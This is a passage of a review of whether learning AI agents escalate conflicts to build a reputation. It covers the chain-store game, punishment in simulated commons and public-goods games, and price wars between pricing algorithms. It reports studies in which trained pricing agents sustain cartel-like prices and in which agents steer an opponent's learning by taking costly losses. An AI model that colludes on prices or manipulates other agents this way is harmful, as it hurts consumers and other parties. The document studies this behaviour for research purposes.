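# Do learning AI agents escalate conflicts to build a reputation?

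## What reputation-driven escalation is and how an agent could learn it

Reputation-driven escalation means escalating a conflict at an immediate loss because doing so changes how later opponents will treat the agent. The agent may punish, refuse a deal, fight or raise a threat. It recovers the loss, if at all, once others expect it to be tough and give way. Economists and biologists have studied this pattern in firms and animals for decades. Software agents now bargain, set prices and play strategic games against one another, and experiments can examine whether they learn it too.

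An agent holds out when it refuses an offer that is better than no deal, in the hope of getting better offers later. Suppose an agent sells used machines for its owner. A machine is worth 60 to the owner, a buyer offers 70, and the agent refuses. If the buyer walks away and nobody hears of the refusal, the agent has lost a profit of 10. But suppose the next five buyers can look up the agent's past dealings, and each opens at 75 instead of 70 because they expect it to refuse 70 again. The refusal then costs 10 and brings in an extra 25. With only one later buyer, it would bring in just 5, and refusing would be a mistake.

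*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI agents can fail, uses "conflict" for any outcome among agents with partly shared interests where a different outcome would help one agent and hurt none. The refused sale and an overfished lake both count. Escalation is narrower because it requires one agent to do something harmful to another.

### Repeated games and the agents that play them

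Game theorists study this behaviour in repeated games, in which players play the same short game over many rounds and can react to earlier ones. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does (5 against 3 if the other cooperates, 1 against 0 if the other defects), so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 point each.

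When the game is repeated, a player can use a move to reward or punish earlier play, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains. Suppose both players respond to any defection by defecting forever, and each round is followed by another with probability w. Steady cooperation yields an expected total of 3/(1 − w). Defecting now yields 5 immediately and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation is at least as good whenever w is one half or more.

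Chicken, which biologists call the hawk-dove game, has a different structure. *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* (Baker, Dall and Rankin, 2012) analyses a version in which two animals contest a resource worth v, and the loser of a fight loses an amount c that is larger than v. If v = 4 and c = 6, two hawks average (v − c)/2 = −1 each and two doves average v/2 = 2 each. A hawk that meets a dove gets v = 4 and the dove gets 0. The best reply to a hawk is to play dove, because 0 is more than −1.

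A reputation for always being aggressive is very useful in Chicken but useless in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where opponents defect against a player who is sure to defect. A reputation for answering defection with defection does help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Retaliating doesn't lower a player's payoff in that round, because defecting against a defector earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. It hurts the player only if it sets off a run of mutual defection that a more forgiving player would have avoided. Learning to retaliate in the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore fairly weak evidence that an agent would fight at a loss. Chicken, bargaining games and the chain-store game below are better places to look for that behavior.

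Two sorts of agent matter here. A reinforcement-learning agent tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each, and adjusts itself so that actions with good results become more frequent. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, used one of the simplest kinds, Q-learning. The agent keeps a table Q(s, a) that estimates the long-run worth of each action a in each situation s. After acting, getting reward r and landing in a new situation s′, it updates the entry:

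Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here β sets how fast the table changes (0.01 in their runs) and γ sets how much the future counts (0.99). The γ term lets a later gain make up for an earlier loss. The machine seller gets a reward of 10 for accepting 70 and 0 for refusing it, so refusing has the higher estimated value only if the seller has learned to value the situation after a refusal over the situation after a sale by more than 10.

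That rule doesn't require a theory of what buyers think, but the set-up has to be favorable in three ways. The agent has to try refusing often enough to find out what follows. Buyers have to respond within the stretch of play over which the agent counts its reward. And for a table like this one, the agent's description of its situation has to include some sign of its own standing. Otherwise the two situations look identical, and the later gain never reaches the entry for "refuse".

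The other kind of agent is built on a language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train the model further, often with reinforcement learning. To make it an agent, a surrounding program describes the situation to it, carries out the move it replies with and reports the result. The model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed during play. But the text it receives grows as play continues, so it may play round twenty quite differently from round one. This is called in-context adaptation. Such an agent could have learned to build a reputation in two ways. Training may have rewarded doing so, or the model may have absorbed the idea from human writing, which has many examples of haggling, strikes and deterrence doctrine.

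### The chain-store game

The standard model of fighting for a reputation comes from a puzzle that the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A chain store has a branch in each of several towns. Each town has one potential competitor, and the competitors decide in turn whether to enter the market, knowing what happened in earlier towns. If one enters, the chain either shares the market or fights with ruinously low prices.

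Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, assign payoffs to each outcome of the game. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the chain gets a, which is more than 1. If the entrant comes in and the chain gives way, the entrant gets b, a number between 0 and 1, and the chain gets 0. If the entrant comes in and the chain fights, the entrant gets b − 1, which is a loss, and the chain gets −1.

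Selten's argument works backwards from the last town and contradicts the common-sense strategy of fighting the first few entrants to scare off the rest. In the last town, the chain has no later entrants to deter, so it gives way. The last entrant can work this out, so it enters. In the town before that, a fight would cost the chain 1 and could not change what happens in the last town, so the chain gives way there as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every entrant enters and the chain never fights. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out the odd implication that even an entrant that had watched the chain fight every predecessor would confidently expect it to give way. Selten found the logic sound but the prediction unbelievable, so he called the problem the "chain-store paradox".

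The two 1982 papers traced the problem to Selten's assumption that everyone knows the chain's payoffs, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. Kreps and Wilson let entrants think there is a small probability that the chain is "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to giving way. Milgrom and Roberts let them suspect that the chain follows a fixed rule of always fighting or always sharing. In both models, an ordinary chain, for which fighting is a pure loss, has a reason to imitate a tough one, because giving way once would expose it and every later entrant would come in.

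In Kreps and Wilson's solution, the chain's reputation is the probability p that entrants assign to its being tough. With n towns left to play, including the current one, an entrant stays out if p is above b^n and enters if p is below it. Suppose p starts at 1% and b = 0.5, so that an entrant gains 0.5 if the chain gives way and loses 0.5 if it fights. The threshold b^n is 0.78% with seven towns left and 1.56% with six, so the chain deters entry while at least seven towns remain.

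| Towns left | Bar for deterrence | Reputation | Chance that entry meets a fight | Entrant's expected gain from entering | Entrant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.39% | 1% | 100% | −0.50 | stays out |
| 7 | 0.78% | 1% | 64% | −0.14 | stays out |
| 6 | 1.56% | 1% | 32% | +0.18 | enters |
| 5, after a fight at 6 | 3.13% | 3.13% | 50% | 0 | indifferent |

The figure with six towns left is 32% because an ordinary chain randomizes at that point. If it never fought there, entrants would take a single fight as proof that the chain was tough and stay out of the remaining five towns, which is well worth the loss of 1 from fighting. But entrants would learn nothing from a fight if an ordinary chain always fought there, so its reputation would stay at 1% and the next entrant would still come in. It therefore fights about 31% of the time, just often enough that a fight raises its reputation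 to the bar for the next town.

With 20 towns and a = 2, the first 14 entrants stay out and an ordinary chain has an expected payoff of 28, compared with 0 under Selten's argument. If the first entrant entered by mistake, giving way would spare the chain a loss of 1 but forfeit an expected 26 from later towns.

A tiny doubt has a large effect in this model. Cutting the prior from one in a hundred to one in a thousand raises the number of towns the chain needs only from seven to ten. The chain must also be patient, because Kreps and Wilson find that an ordinary chain gives way at the first entry if it discounts each later town by a factor below 1/(a + 1), which is one third when a = 2. The chain earns its 28 mostly by being ready to fight entrants who never come, so an observer who counted price wars would see hardly any. This makes the behaviour harder to find in learning agents, and also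 harder for them to learn, since an agent that nobody challenges gets no practice in responding.

Fighting becomes common when both sides are trying to build a reputation. Kreps and Wilson also consider a version in which the chain faces the same entrant repeatedly and is itself unsure whether that entrant will enter regardless. The result is a long game of Chicken in which each side dares the other to fight another round, even when it is nearly certain from the start that both will take losses. Two AI agents that each try to look tough would be in this position.

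Outside information can weaken this mechanism. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds a public signal about the chain's true type at the end of every period. If the chain is ordinary, the signals tend to reveal this over time and erode the reputation it built by fighting. In the early part of a very long game, all entrants still stay out if a fight costs the chain less than a certain threshold. Above that threshold, complete deterrence fails however patient the chain is. A software agent whose developer publishes its test behavior may be closer to this case than to the original model.

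Berger and De Silva (2021), in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, point out that the entry game, the refusal of an unfair split and the punishment of someone who declines to help are all the same deterrence game. A challenger either leaves the defender alone or takes something, and a defender who has lost something can then yield, or retaliate and lose more. The seller who refuses 70 and the chain store that fights an entrant are both defenders who retaliate.

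### What counts as reputation-building

Milgrom and Roberts define a player's reputation as the beliefs others hold about its unknown characteristics, from which they predict what it will do. Building one by escalation involves four things:

1. The act costs the agent something now, compared with another act open to it.
2. Any return comes only through what others do later.
3. The act works by changing what those others expect of the agent.
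4. The agent would stop if nobody could learn from the act.

Some familiar kinds of aggression don't meet this definition. An agent that fights for a prize worth more than it loses in the fight gains regardless of how others behave later. A price war that bankrupts a rival removes it whatever the rival expects. Milgrom and Roberts designed their model to exclude this motive, so the chain never recovers its losses in the town where it fights. The definition also doesn't require success, so the machine seller is building a reputation even if the next buyers turn out not to care.

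The last condition is the most useful in practice because an experimenter can test it. The experimenter can announce a final round, hide the agent's identity or wipe the opponent's memory, and then check whether the agent stops the costly act. If the act came from spite, a dislike of unequal shares, or a policy fixed in advance, we would expect it to continue.

### Whose expectations change, and where they sit

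Retaliation against the same partner is the simplest behaviour of this family. Agent A punishes B so that B will treat A better next time, and no third party is involved. In the chain-store game with an ordinary entrant, Kreps and Wilson get the same play whether the chain meets many entrants once each or one entrant many times. For learning agents, the distinction between influencing a partner and influencing onlookers matters a great deal when interpreting evidence, because a program that copies its partner's last move will retaliate without any sensitivity to who else is watching.

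Steering an opponent's learning is another matter. Here A acts on the process that changes B's behaviour from one game to the next. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, describe the two parties. A naive learner improves its own reward after each batch of episodes, an episode being one stretch of play before a reset, and treats everybody else as part of the scenery. A learning-aware agent sees several episodes in a row and adds up its reward across all of them, so a loss in an early episode can pay if it pushes the naive learner's next updates in the right direction. In the Chicken game above, an agent could keep playing hawk at −1 a round until the other's training had drifted to dove, then collect 4 a round. (The most that such steering could be expected to secure is roughly the Stackelberg value, what a player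 could get by committing publicly to a strategy and letting the other reply as best it can.)

Reputation in the everyday sense is reputation with observers, where A's treatment of B changes how C treats A. Baker and colleagues isolate this effect by modelling a population in which no two animals meet twice. Some of the animals eavesdrop, playing dove against an opponent that won its last contest and hawk against one that lost. Aggression and all-out fights are both generally more frequent when the population includes eavesdroppers, because winning one contest makes an eavesdropper back down in the next.

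In all of these cases, something in or around the opponent has to store the changed expectation. For AI agents, that can happen in three places.

The opponent's expectation about A can be stored in its weights. It forms slowly over many games of training and persists after an episode ends. "Expectation" is a loose word here, because a naive learner can learn to give way without holding any belief about A.

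The opponent's context or memory changes much more quickly. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, half of them against other learners and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies. The agents weren't told which they faced, so to do well they had to work it out from the moves so far. Agents trained on the fixed strategies learned to reach a good reply within a single episode, with no change to their weights. An opponent can exploit an agent that adapts this fast just as quickly. Weis and colleagues confirmed this by training a new agent against an adaptive agent whose weights were frozen, and the new agent learned to take the larger share. An agent loses what is in its context at the reset, unless the designers give it a memory that carries over.

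A public record, such as a rating, a label or a log of past deals, can preserve a reputation and carry it to complete strangers, but it has no effect unless others act on it. Anastassacos and colleagues gave ten Q-learners public labels, good or bad, assigned by a central rule that marks an agent as good for helping good partners and for refusing to help bad ones. When the benefit of helping is five times the cost, models in which agents copy successful neighbours predict about 70% cooperation under that rule. The Q-learners did hardly better with it than with a useless rule, and even at ten times the cost they reached only about 40%. They had mostly learned to defect regardless of their partner's label, and agents have no reason to earn a good label if nobody uses it. Their game concerns a reputation for helpfulness, but a reputation for toughness is likewise not worth fighting for until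 others start to take notice of it.

Deterrence can fail when challengers learn more about a defender's past. In Berger and De Silva's model, challengers can pay a small fee to check that past. If they see only the defender's last action, deterrence often takes hold. If they see exactly how often the defender has fought, defenders converge on fighting just often enough to deter. Because they then all look alike, checking is no longer worth the fee, and deterrence collapses.

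### Acting as if

Kreps and Wilson's chain store reasons about what entrants believe, but few other agents in this literature do. The animals in Baker and colleagues' model inherit their strategy, and the aggressive ones spread because they leave more offspring. Berger and De Silva's defenders switch to whatever strategy does best against the current population, without considering the future. Many starting points still lead to a population of fighters whom challengers leave alone, though if nearly all challengers take and nearly all defenders yield at the start, the population stays that way. A process that rewards results, such as reinforcement learning, can therefore make an agent behave like a reputation-builder even if the agent does not represent that aim.

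A recent experiment with language models shows what this can look like from the outside. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) trained small models by reinforcement learning to set prices as rival sellers. In seven of nine training runs of one design, the resulting model set its price at twice its cost from the first period. When its rival cut the price by 10%, the model matched the full cut, although a cut about a third as large would have earned it the most immediate profit. This retaliation was costly, but it made undercutting unprofitable for the rival.

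But the training episodes lasted 16 periods, and the models could see the period number. A seller that cut prices to influence its rival's later behavior should do so less as the end approaches. None of the models learned to do this, and pairs that held their price kept holding it to period 100. The researchers also multiplied all prices by ten, which doesn't change the strategic problem. Most of the seven kept their high prices or nearly so, but two dropped theirs and sold mostly at cost in 37 and 39 of 40 sessions. The paper describes the trained agents as "partly rules about numbers".

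Such a seller fails the fourth condition during play, because it carries on even when told that this is the last period. It may meet the condition if we look at training instead. If it were trained afresh among rivals that cannot react to its prices, it might never start retaliating, which would mean that the habit exists only because others once learned from it. An agent that represents the aim should drop the costly act as soon as the audience leaves. One that has only the habit will continue without an audience, so a machine seller of this kind would still refuse 70 from the last buyer it ever meets.

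## Costly punishment in simulated commons and public-goods games

Researchers have studied punishment among learning agents mainly in groups that depend on something shared. In a commons game, every agent can draw on a stock, such as the fish in a lake, that overuse will exhaust. In a public-goods game, one agent's effort benefits everybody. In both games, each agent does best by leaving the restraint or the effort to the others. Groups often cooperate more when their members can hurt one another, but in most of these experiments the agents either have no choice about punishing or are rewarded for it. The increase in cooperation is therefore usually not good evidence that agents learn to punish at a loss in order to change how others behave.

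Clean Up, which researchers first built to study agents that dislike unequal payoffs, is a typical game of this kind. Players move around a small two-dimensional world with an orchard and a polluted river. They earn a point for each apple they eat and nothing for cleaning the river, but apples stop growing if nobody cleans it. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) uses a version with two types of pollution. Players also have to agree on which type to clean, because cleaning both equally does no good.

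Each player can fire a beam at others nearby. A hit freezes the target for 25 time steps and leaves a mark on it. If the target is hit again before the mark fades, it is removed for 25 steps and loses 10 points, the value of ten apples. The shooter loses no points for firing, but it can't move or do anything else in that step.

Researchers call games like Clean Up sequential social dilemmas. In these games, cooperating or defecting takes a series of actions rather than the single move it takes in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent in Clean Up sees only coloured pixels, and has to learn to walk, aim and tell a cleaner from an idler before it can do anything like cooperating or punishing.

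Suppose an agent freezes a player who eats without ever cleaning. This counts as reputation-building only if the agent itself chose to do it, took an immediate loss by doing it, and can recover that loss only through changes in how others behave.

### Fighting over food

Agents have a selfish reason to fire the beam. A frozen player can't eat, so an agent that zaps a rival next to a ripe apple gets the apple. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that agents in their games have this incentive, and suggest that the earliest zapping in their runs may have simply targeted anyone who might compete for a visible berry. An agent that does this gains immediately, however its victim or any onlooker behaves later, so it has learned aggression because food is scarce, not because a reputation is useful.

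*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) showed that the environment can shape agents' behaviour even when reputation plays no part. In one of its games, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a single prey, and both get a reward if they are close together when one of them catches it. How cooperatively the wolves learned to hunt depended on how much larger the reward was for a joint capture and how close together they had to be.

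Agents may stop fighting when food is plentiful. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes a foraging game in which berries regrow so fast that agents don't have to compete for them. The agents act at random at first, so they zap one another often, and then they learn to stop. They stop soonest in a version of the game with no rules about what to eat. The comparison with Clean Up is imperfect because agents in the berry game lose 20 points for firing the beam.

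### Punishment by rule and for pay

The simplest way to model punishment is to make it compulsory. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, put 10,000 Q-learners on a square grid, where each plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. The learners choose only whether to cooperate or defect. In most runs, each cooperator then has a 20% chance of punishing all the defectors next to it. The punisher loses c for each defector it punishes, and each of those defectors loses p.

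Without punishment, about 47% of the learners cooperate. When punishers lose little payoff by punishing, cooperation rises steadily as the penalty grows. When they lose a lot, cooperation changes abruptly at a threshold penalty. With the punisher's loss, c, at 0.4, cooperation died out in a run with a penalty of 0.62 and recovered to a high level in a run with 0.63. Below the threshold, the population cooperates less than it would without punishment. A cooperator surrounded by four defectors can expect to lose 0.2 × 4 × 0.4 = 0.32 a round by punishing them, and it can avoid that loss only by defecting. Close to the threshold, the same settings can lead to either outcome, depending on whether cooperators happen to form clusters that then grow.

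These learners find that punishing lowers their own payoff, but none of them ever decides to punish. The model also doesn't let agents cooperate while leaving the punishing to others, which is the option that would most tempt a selfish agent.

The agents in the berry game do decide for themselves. Twelve agents learn together, with eight playing in each 1,000-step episode. A berry is worth 4 points, but berries of one colour are poisonous. A hundred steps after eating a poisonous berry, a player starts to get only 1 point per berry. The delay is so long that agents never learn to avoid the poison on their own.

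Köster and colleagues then made the poisonous berry taboo. An agent that eats one is marked, meaning that the other agents see it in a different colour. An agent that is zapped loses 35 points, whether or not it is marked. The shooter loses 20 points if the target is unmarked but gains a net 15 if it is marked. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an earlier version of the study, explains that the shooter of a marked agent receives the target's 35 points but still loses 20 for using the beam.

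Agents are therefore rewarded for punishing those who break the taboo. Agents learned to do this, other agents learned to avoid the poisonous berries, and the group earned more than it did without rules, even though each punishment destroys 20 points overall. Punishments of marked agents first became more common, as agents got better at delivering them, and then declined as agents ate fewer taboo berries. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, raised the group's earnings further in the middle of training, apparently because it gave agents more practice at punishing.

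So punishment did change how others behaved, but the punisher didn't benefit from the change. Berries were so plentiful that an agent gained nothing when its neighbours stopped eating poison, and it lost a source of 15 points whenever an offender reformed. It therefore did better if others kept offending, whereas an agent building a reputation would want its threats to work so well that it never had to carry them out.

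Köster and colleagues also placed trained agents in an empty room with one marked player, with nobody watching and learning switched off. The agents still zapped the marked player. An agent that punishes to collect a reward would do this, but an agent that had learned a habit of punishing for some other reason probably would too.

Vinitsky and colleagues give their agents a built-in motive to punish. Every zap is public, as is every chance to zap that an agent passes up. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would disapprove of a player's behaviour. The agent gets a bonus for zapping a player if the classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for zapping anyone else. In Clean Up, the bonus is 1 point, the same as for an apple.

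Groups with this motive earned more than groups without it, even not counting the bonuses. In Clean Up, agents zapped more than before. In a second game, where agents plant berries, they zapped about as often as agents without the motive, so the improvement must have come from whom they zapped and when. The motive can also entrench a bad norm. Some of the planting groups settled on blue berries, though every agent preferred either red or green.

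Vinitsky and colleagues normally stop training the classifier after a while, but in a side experiment they let it keep learning. The group's earnings in Clean Up rose sharply early on and then fell. The researchers aren't sure why, but one of their explanations is that punishment worked too well. Once agents stop doing something, the classifier gets no new examples of it and may stop classifying it as something the group disapproves of. Deterrence would then weaken, and the behaviour could return.

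### When punishing costs the punisher

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, come closest to testing whether agents will punish at a loss. They ran the same experiment twice, once where punishing a defector brought the punisher a small net loss and once where it brought a small net gain.

Dasgupta and Musolesi trained populations of five agents for 2,000 episodes and repeated every experiment 20 times. At the start of each episode, every agent gets a partner for ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. With direct punishment, each player decides after every round whether to punish the other. With third-party punishment, two outsiders chosen at random each decide whether to punish one of the players. Some populations have both kinds of punishment. Each agent uses separate neural networks to choose partners, to play and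 to punish, and trains them with a version of Q-learning.

Each agent also has a reputation, a public number that goes up by 1 when it cooperates and down by 1 when it defects. Punishing a defector ("just" punishment) adds 2, and punishing a cooperator ("unjust" punishment) subtracts 3. In half of the set-ups, agents choose their partners after seeing everyone's number, and an agent that others choose plays more games. In the other half, the pairing is random.

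An agent that punishes another loses 10, and its target loses 3. A just punisher gets 7 back in one scheme, for a net loss of 3, and 12 back in the other, for a net gain of 2. An unjust punisher gets nothing back.

The outcome depended on this five-point difference. When just punishment lost the punisher 3 points, agents in all six set-ups failed to learn to punish, and every population collapsed into defection. This happened even in the set-ups with partner choice, where a punisher might have made up its losses by being chosen as a partner more often. When just punishment earned the punisher 2 points, agents in all six set-ups learned to punish, and cooperation became the norm.

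Unjust punishment also appeared, even in the scheme that rewarded just punishment. Under direct punishment, it was widespread at first and discouraged agents from learning to cooperate. From about episode 140, agents began to discover that punishing defectors was profitable, and there were many defectors to punish. Cooperation began to rise quickly around episode 350. By episode 475, little punishment remained, nearly all of it just, and about a tenth of the agents were still defecting. In populations without partner choice, cooperation then fluctuated, as agents cooperated more for a while, some started to free-ride, and punishment increased again.

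Third-party punishment produced more cooperation, and produced it sooner, but the agents never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suspect that defectors disappeared too quickly for all the agents to learn whom to punish. The punishing network also keeps choosing at random a fifth of the time, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same setting applied under direct punishment. Populations with both forms of punishment cooperated the most but earned the least, since they had twice as many opportunities to waste 10 points punishing a cooperator.

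The early wave of unjust punishment looks more like trial and error than an attempt to get ahead of rivals, especially as the agents begin by acting at random almost nine times in ten. Dasgupta and Musolesi mention research suggesting that agents who compete for partners may punish cooperators to damage the cooperators' standing. In this design, however, a punishment leaves the target's reputation unchanged and lowers the punisher's own.

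Across these experiments, what the agents learned follows the immediate payoff closely.

| Punishment | Immediate effect on the punisher | Did agents learn to do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Köster and colleagues: target broke a taboo | +15 | Yes |
| Köster and colleagues: target broke no taboo | −20 | No, they unlearned it |
| Vinitsky and colleagues, Clean Up: group disapproves of the target | +1, from the built-in motive | Yes |
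| Dasgupta and Musolesi: just, with the larger payment | +2 | Yes |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi: just, with the smaller payment | −3 | No |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi: unjust | −10 | Mostly unlearned, but it persisted among third parties |

Only the −3 case tests reputation-building, because it is the only one where punishing lowers the punisher's reward now and could plausibly raise it later. In the berry game, an agent has nothing to gain later from zapping an innocent neighbour.

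Even the −3 case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network that determines whether to punish receives only what the two players did in the last round. Without information about the agent's own reputation, it would have difficulty connecting a loss now with a gain later. When Dasgupta and Musolesi gave this network information about reputations, though, cooperation fell.

The reward for a good reputation may also have been too small to encourage punishment. In the populations that learned to cooperate, agents with a choice of partner picked cooperators almost every time. They showed no general preference for agents that punish, though under direct punishment they came to favour those that punished justly. An agent can therefore attract partners by cooperating, giving up less reward than it would by punishing.

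### The second-order free-rider problem

Dasgupta and Musolesi attribute the failure to the second-order free-rider problem. An ordinary free rider in Clean Up eats apples while others clean the river, whereas a second-order free rider does its share of the cleaning but leaves others to punish those who don't. It benefits from the clean river as much as the punishers do, without bearing the cost of punishing or risking retaliation. If every agent does this, nobody punishes, and the ordinary free riders take over.

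The problem gets worse as the group grows. Suppose an agent loses 3 by punishing an overfisher, and the punishment leaves extra fish worth 10 in the lake, which the whole group shares equally. In a group of two, the punisher's share is 5, so it gains 2 overall. In a group of five, its share is 2, so it loses 1 overall, while each bystander gains 2 without punishing anyone. In a group of fifty, its share is 0.2, so it loses 2.8 overall. The group as a whole gains 7 in all three cases.

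This arithmetic omits a further difficulty for learning agents. An overfisher that learns by trial and error will fish less only after many punishments, perhaps spread over hundreds of episodes. A naive learner that punishes it cannot connect a punishment to a fuller lake many episodes later, though a learning-aware agent could. In a large group, each agent also delivers only a small part of the punishment that the overfisher learns from, so the effect of any one agent's punishment is hard to detect even over a long period.

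Dasgupta and Musolesi varied the size of their populations from 5 to 30 agents and found similar levels of cooperation throughout. With third-party punishment, the larger populations cooperated slightly more. But these agents made a net gain of 2 on each just punishment, so they had no reason to leave punishing to others. The result doesn't show how group size affects punishment that lowers the punisher's own reward.

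Groups have several known ways to keep members from leaving punishment to others. A group can punish members who fail to punish, but this also lowers the punisher's payoff, so members again have a reason to leave it to others. Members can pay in advance into a fund that supports a central enforcer. Or the group can let punishers take something from the offender, as in the berry game. These arrangements may well be sensible for a designer who wants cooperation, but they give agents a reason to punish that is unrelated to their reputations.

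A reputation for toughness could also avoid the problem, because its benefits need not be shared. The chain store, for example, keeps the whole gain from scaring off later entrants. Likewise, if players in Clean Up learned to avoid one agent because it always hits back, that agent would have more apples to itself, and the number of other players would matter much less.

Punishment can build a reputation only if others know who does the punishing, and these experiments make that difficult to find out. Dasgupta and Musolesi's public number combines different kinds of behaviour, so one justified punishment raises it as much as two rounds of cooperation. Under direct punishment, an agent choosing its move doesn't see that number, only what it and its partner did last time. In Vinitsky and colleagues' games, a player's colour shows what it last planted or cleaned, and the classifier learns which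 behaviour attracts a zap. An agent there can learn that it risks being zapped if it eats without cleaning, but it has very little information about which neighbours are likely to zap it.

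## Price wars learned by pricing algorithms

Pricing games allow a more direct test of retaliation than games like Clean Up. An experimenter can force one seller to cut its price for one period, watch how its rival responds, and calculate whether the cut was profitable. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) ran this test on pairs of Q-learners in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. The cut set off a short price war that usually left the price-cutting seller worse off, and the researchers concluded that the sellers had learned to punish undercutting. Later researchers reproduced the price war, but several doubt that it is a punishment.

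### A forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues simulate two firms that sell similar products, which cost 1 per unit to make. In each period, both firms choose at the same time from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. If both charge about 1.47, the competitive price, neither could earn more in that period by changing only its own price. Their combined profit is highest when both charge about 1.93, the monopoly price.

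A seller sees only the two prices from the previous period, so its table covers 15 × 15 = 225 situations. It values profit one period later at 95% of profit now. Both sellers start by choosing prices at random and gradually stop experimenting. Training ends once neither has changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods. By then, they earn about 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make.

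The test then has four steps:

1. The trained sellers, A and B, charge their usual prices.
2. The experimenter makes A charge, for one period, the price that earns it the most if B doesn't react.
3. B replies according to its trained strategy, and A goes back to its own.
4. The experimenter compares A's total discounted profit with what it would have earned without the cut.

In pairs that usually charged 1.78, B replied by cutting its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. A was then free to choose its price again and set it just above B's. Prices climbed back gradually, and most price wars lasted five to seven periods. A's initial cut reduced its discounted profit by 3–4% on average, and more than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable.

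Under the model's demand formula, each seller earns about 0.32 a period at a price of 1.78. Cutting to 1.62 raises A's profit to about 0.36, but A earns only 0.25 in the next period, when both charge about 1.54. A therefore loses about twice as much in the first period of the price war as it gained from the cut.

By the same formula, B gives up almost nothing by retaliating. With A's price at 1.54, B would earn 0.19 by staying at 1.78 but earns 0.25 by dropping to 1.54, very close to the most it could earn in that period. This retaliation is therefore weak evidence that an agent would fight at a loss, as is defecting against a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

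The price war could still be a learned punishment, and Calvano and colleagues give several reasons to think so. Sellers with no memory, which can't punish, learned to price almost competitively. Sellers that gave future profits much less weight also earned far less extra profit (16% when they valued the next period at 35% of the current one). Across training settings, harsher price wars went with higher profits. After a small price cut, both sellers dropped their prices below the reduced price, which seems odd if they were just drifting back to their usual prices.

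### Is the price war a punishment?

One way to check is to force a price up, because a seller that raises its price loses customers to its rival, and the rival has no reason to punish it. But *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) found that price rises set off aggressive price wars too. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment on 1,024 trained pairs. Raising A's price to the monopoly level for one period led B to cut its own price in 960 of the pairs, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average.

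This weakens the argument from small cuts. If a pair of algorithms passes through low prices on its way back from almost any disturbance, it will do so after a small cut whether or not either is punishing the other. But this doesn't rule out deterrence, because a rule of starting a price war after any unusual price would still make undercutting unprofitable. Epivent and Lambin accept that such behaviour is possible in equilibrium.

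The return to high prices is weak evidence as well. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that 89% of their pairs eventually reached the same prices, whatever combination of prices they had charged the period before. Even pairs with random tables returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, though they took nearly three times as long.

They explain the price war as a by-product of how Q-learning settles. As the sellers stop experimenting, they keep meeting the same few situations. The table entries for other situations still hold their starting values or reflect only a few early trials. A forced price change puts the pair in these poorly learned situations, where prices jump about until they reach a familiar combination. High prices last because neither seller tries the alternatives that would earn more. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) supports part of this account. It gives conditions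 under which Q-learning firms hold high prices without punishment, and others under which they do punish.

In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) use a small example to show how the forced-cut test can mislead. Suppose sellers A and B can charge only a high or a low price, and both charge the low one only if A alone did so in the previous period. If A undercuts, both charge the low price for one period and then return to the high one. With profits from the original model, A gains 0.03 from the cut and loses 0.11 in the next period, just as if B had punished it. But if B undercuts, even in every period, A keeps charging the high price.

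A stronger test is therefore to look for the most profitable deviation, including plans that last many periods. If the threat of punishment holds prices up, no such plan should be profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated each seller's best plan against its partner's fixed strategy. The price wars deterred a one-period cut followed by a return to normal, which lost money in 92% of pairs, as in the original study. But they did not deter the best plan, which raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average.

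This conflicts with the original results. Calvano and colleagues report that in about half of their runs, neither seller, starting from the pair's usual prices, could have done better against the other's final strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found only one such pair in 1,024. They suggest that Calvano and colleagues checked only single changes of price, but the 2020 paper describes calculating full best responses, so this may not explain the difference. Training differences could explain some of it. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%.

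Neither test shows why the response arose during training. To find out, one could train B against a seller that cannot react to B's prices.

### Price wars that cost the fighter something

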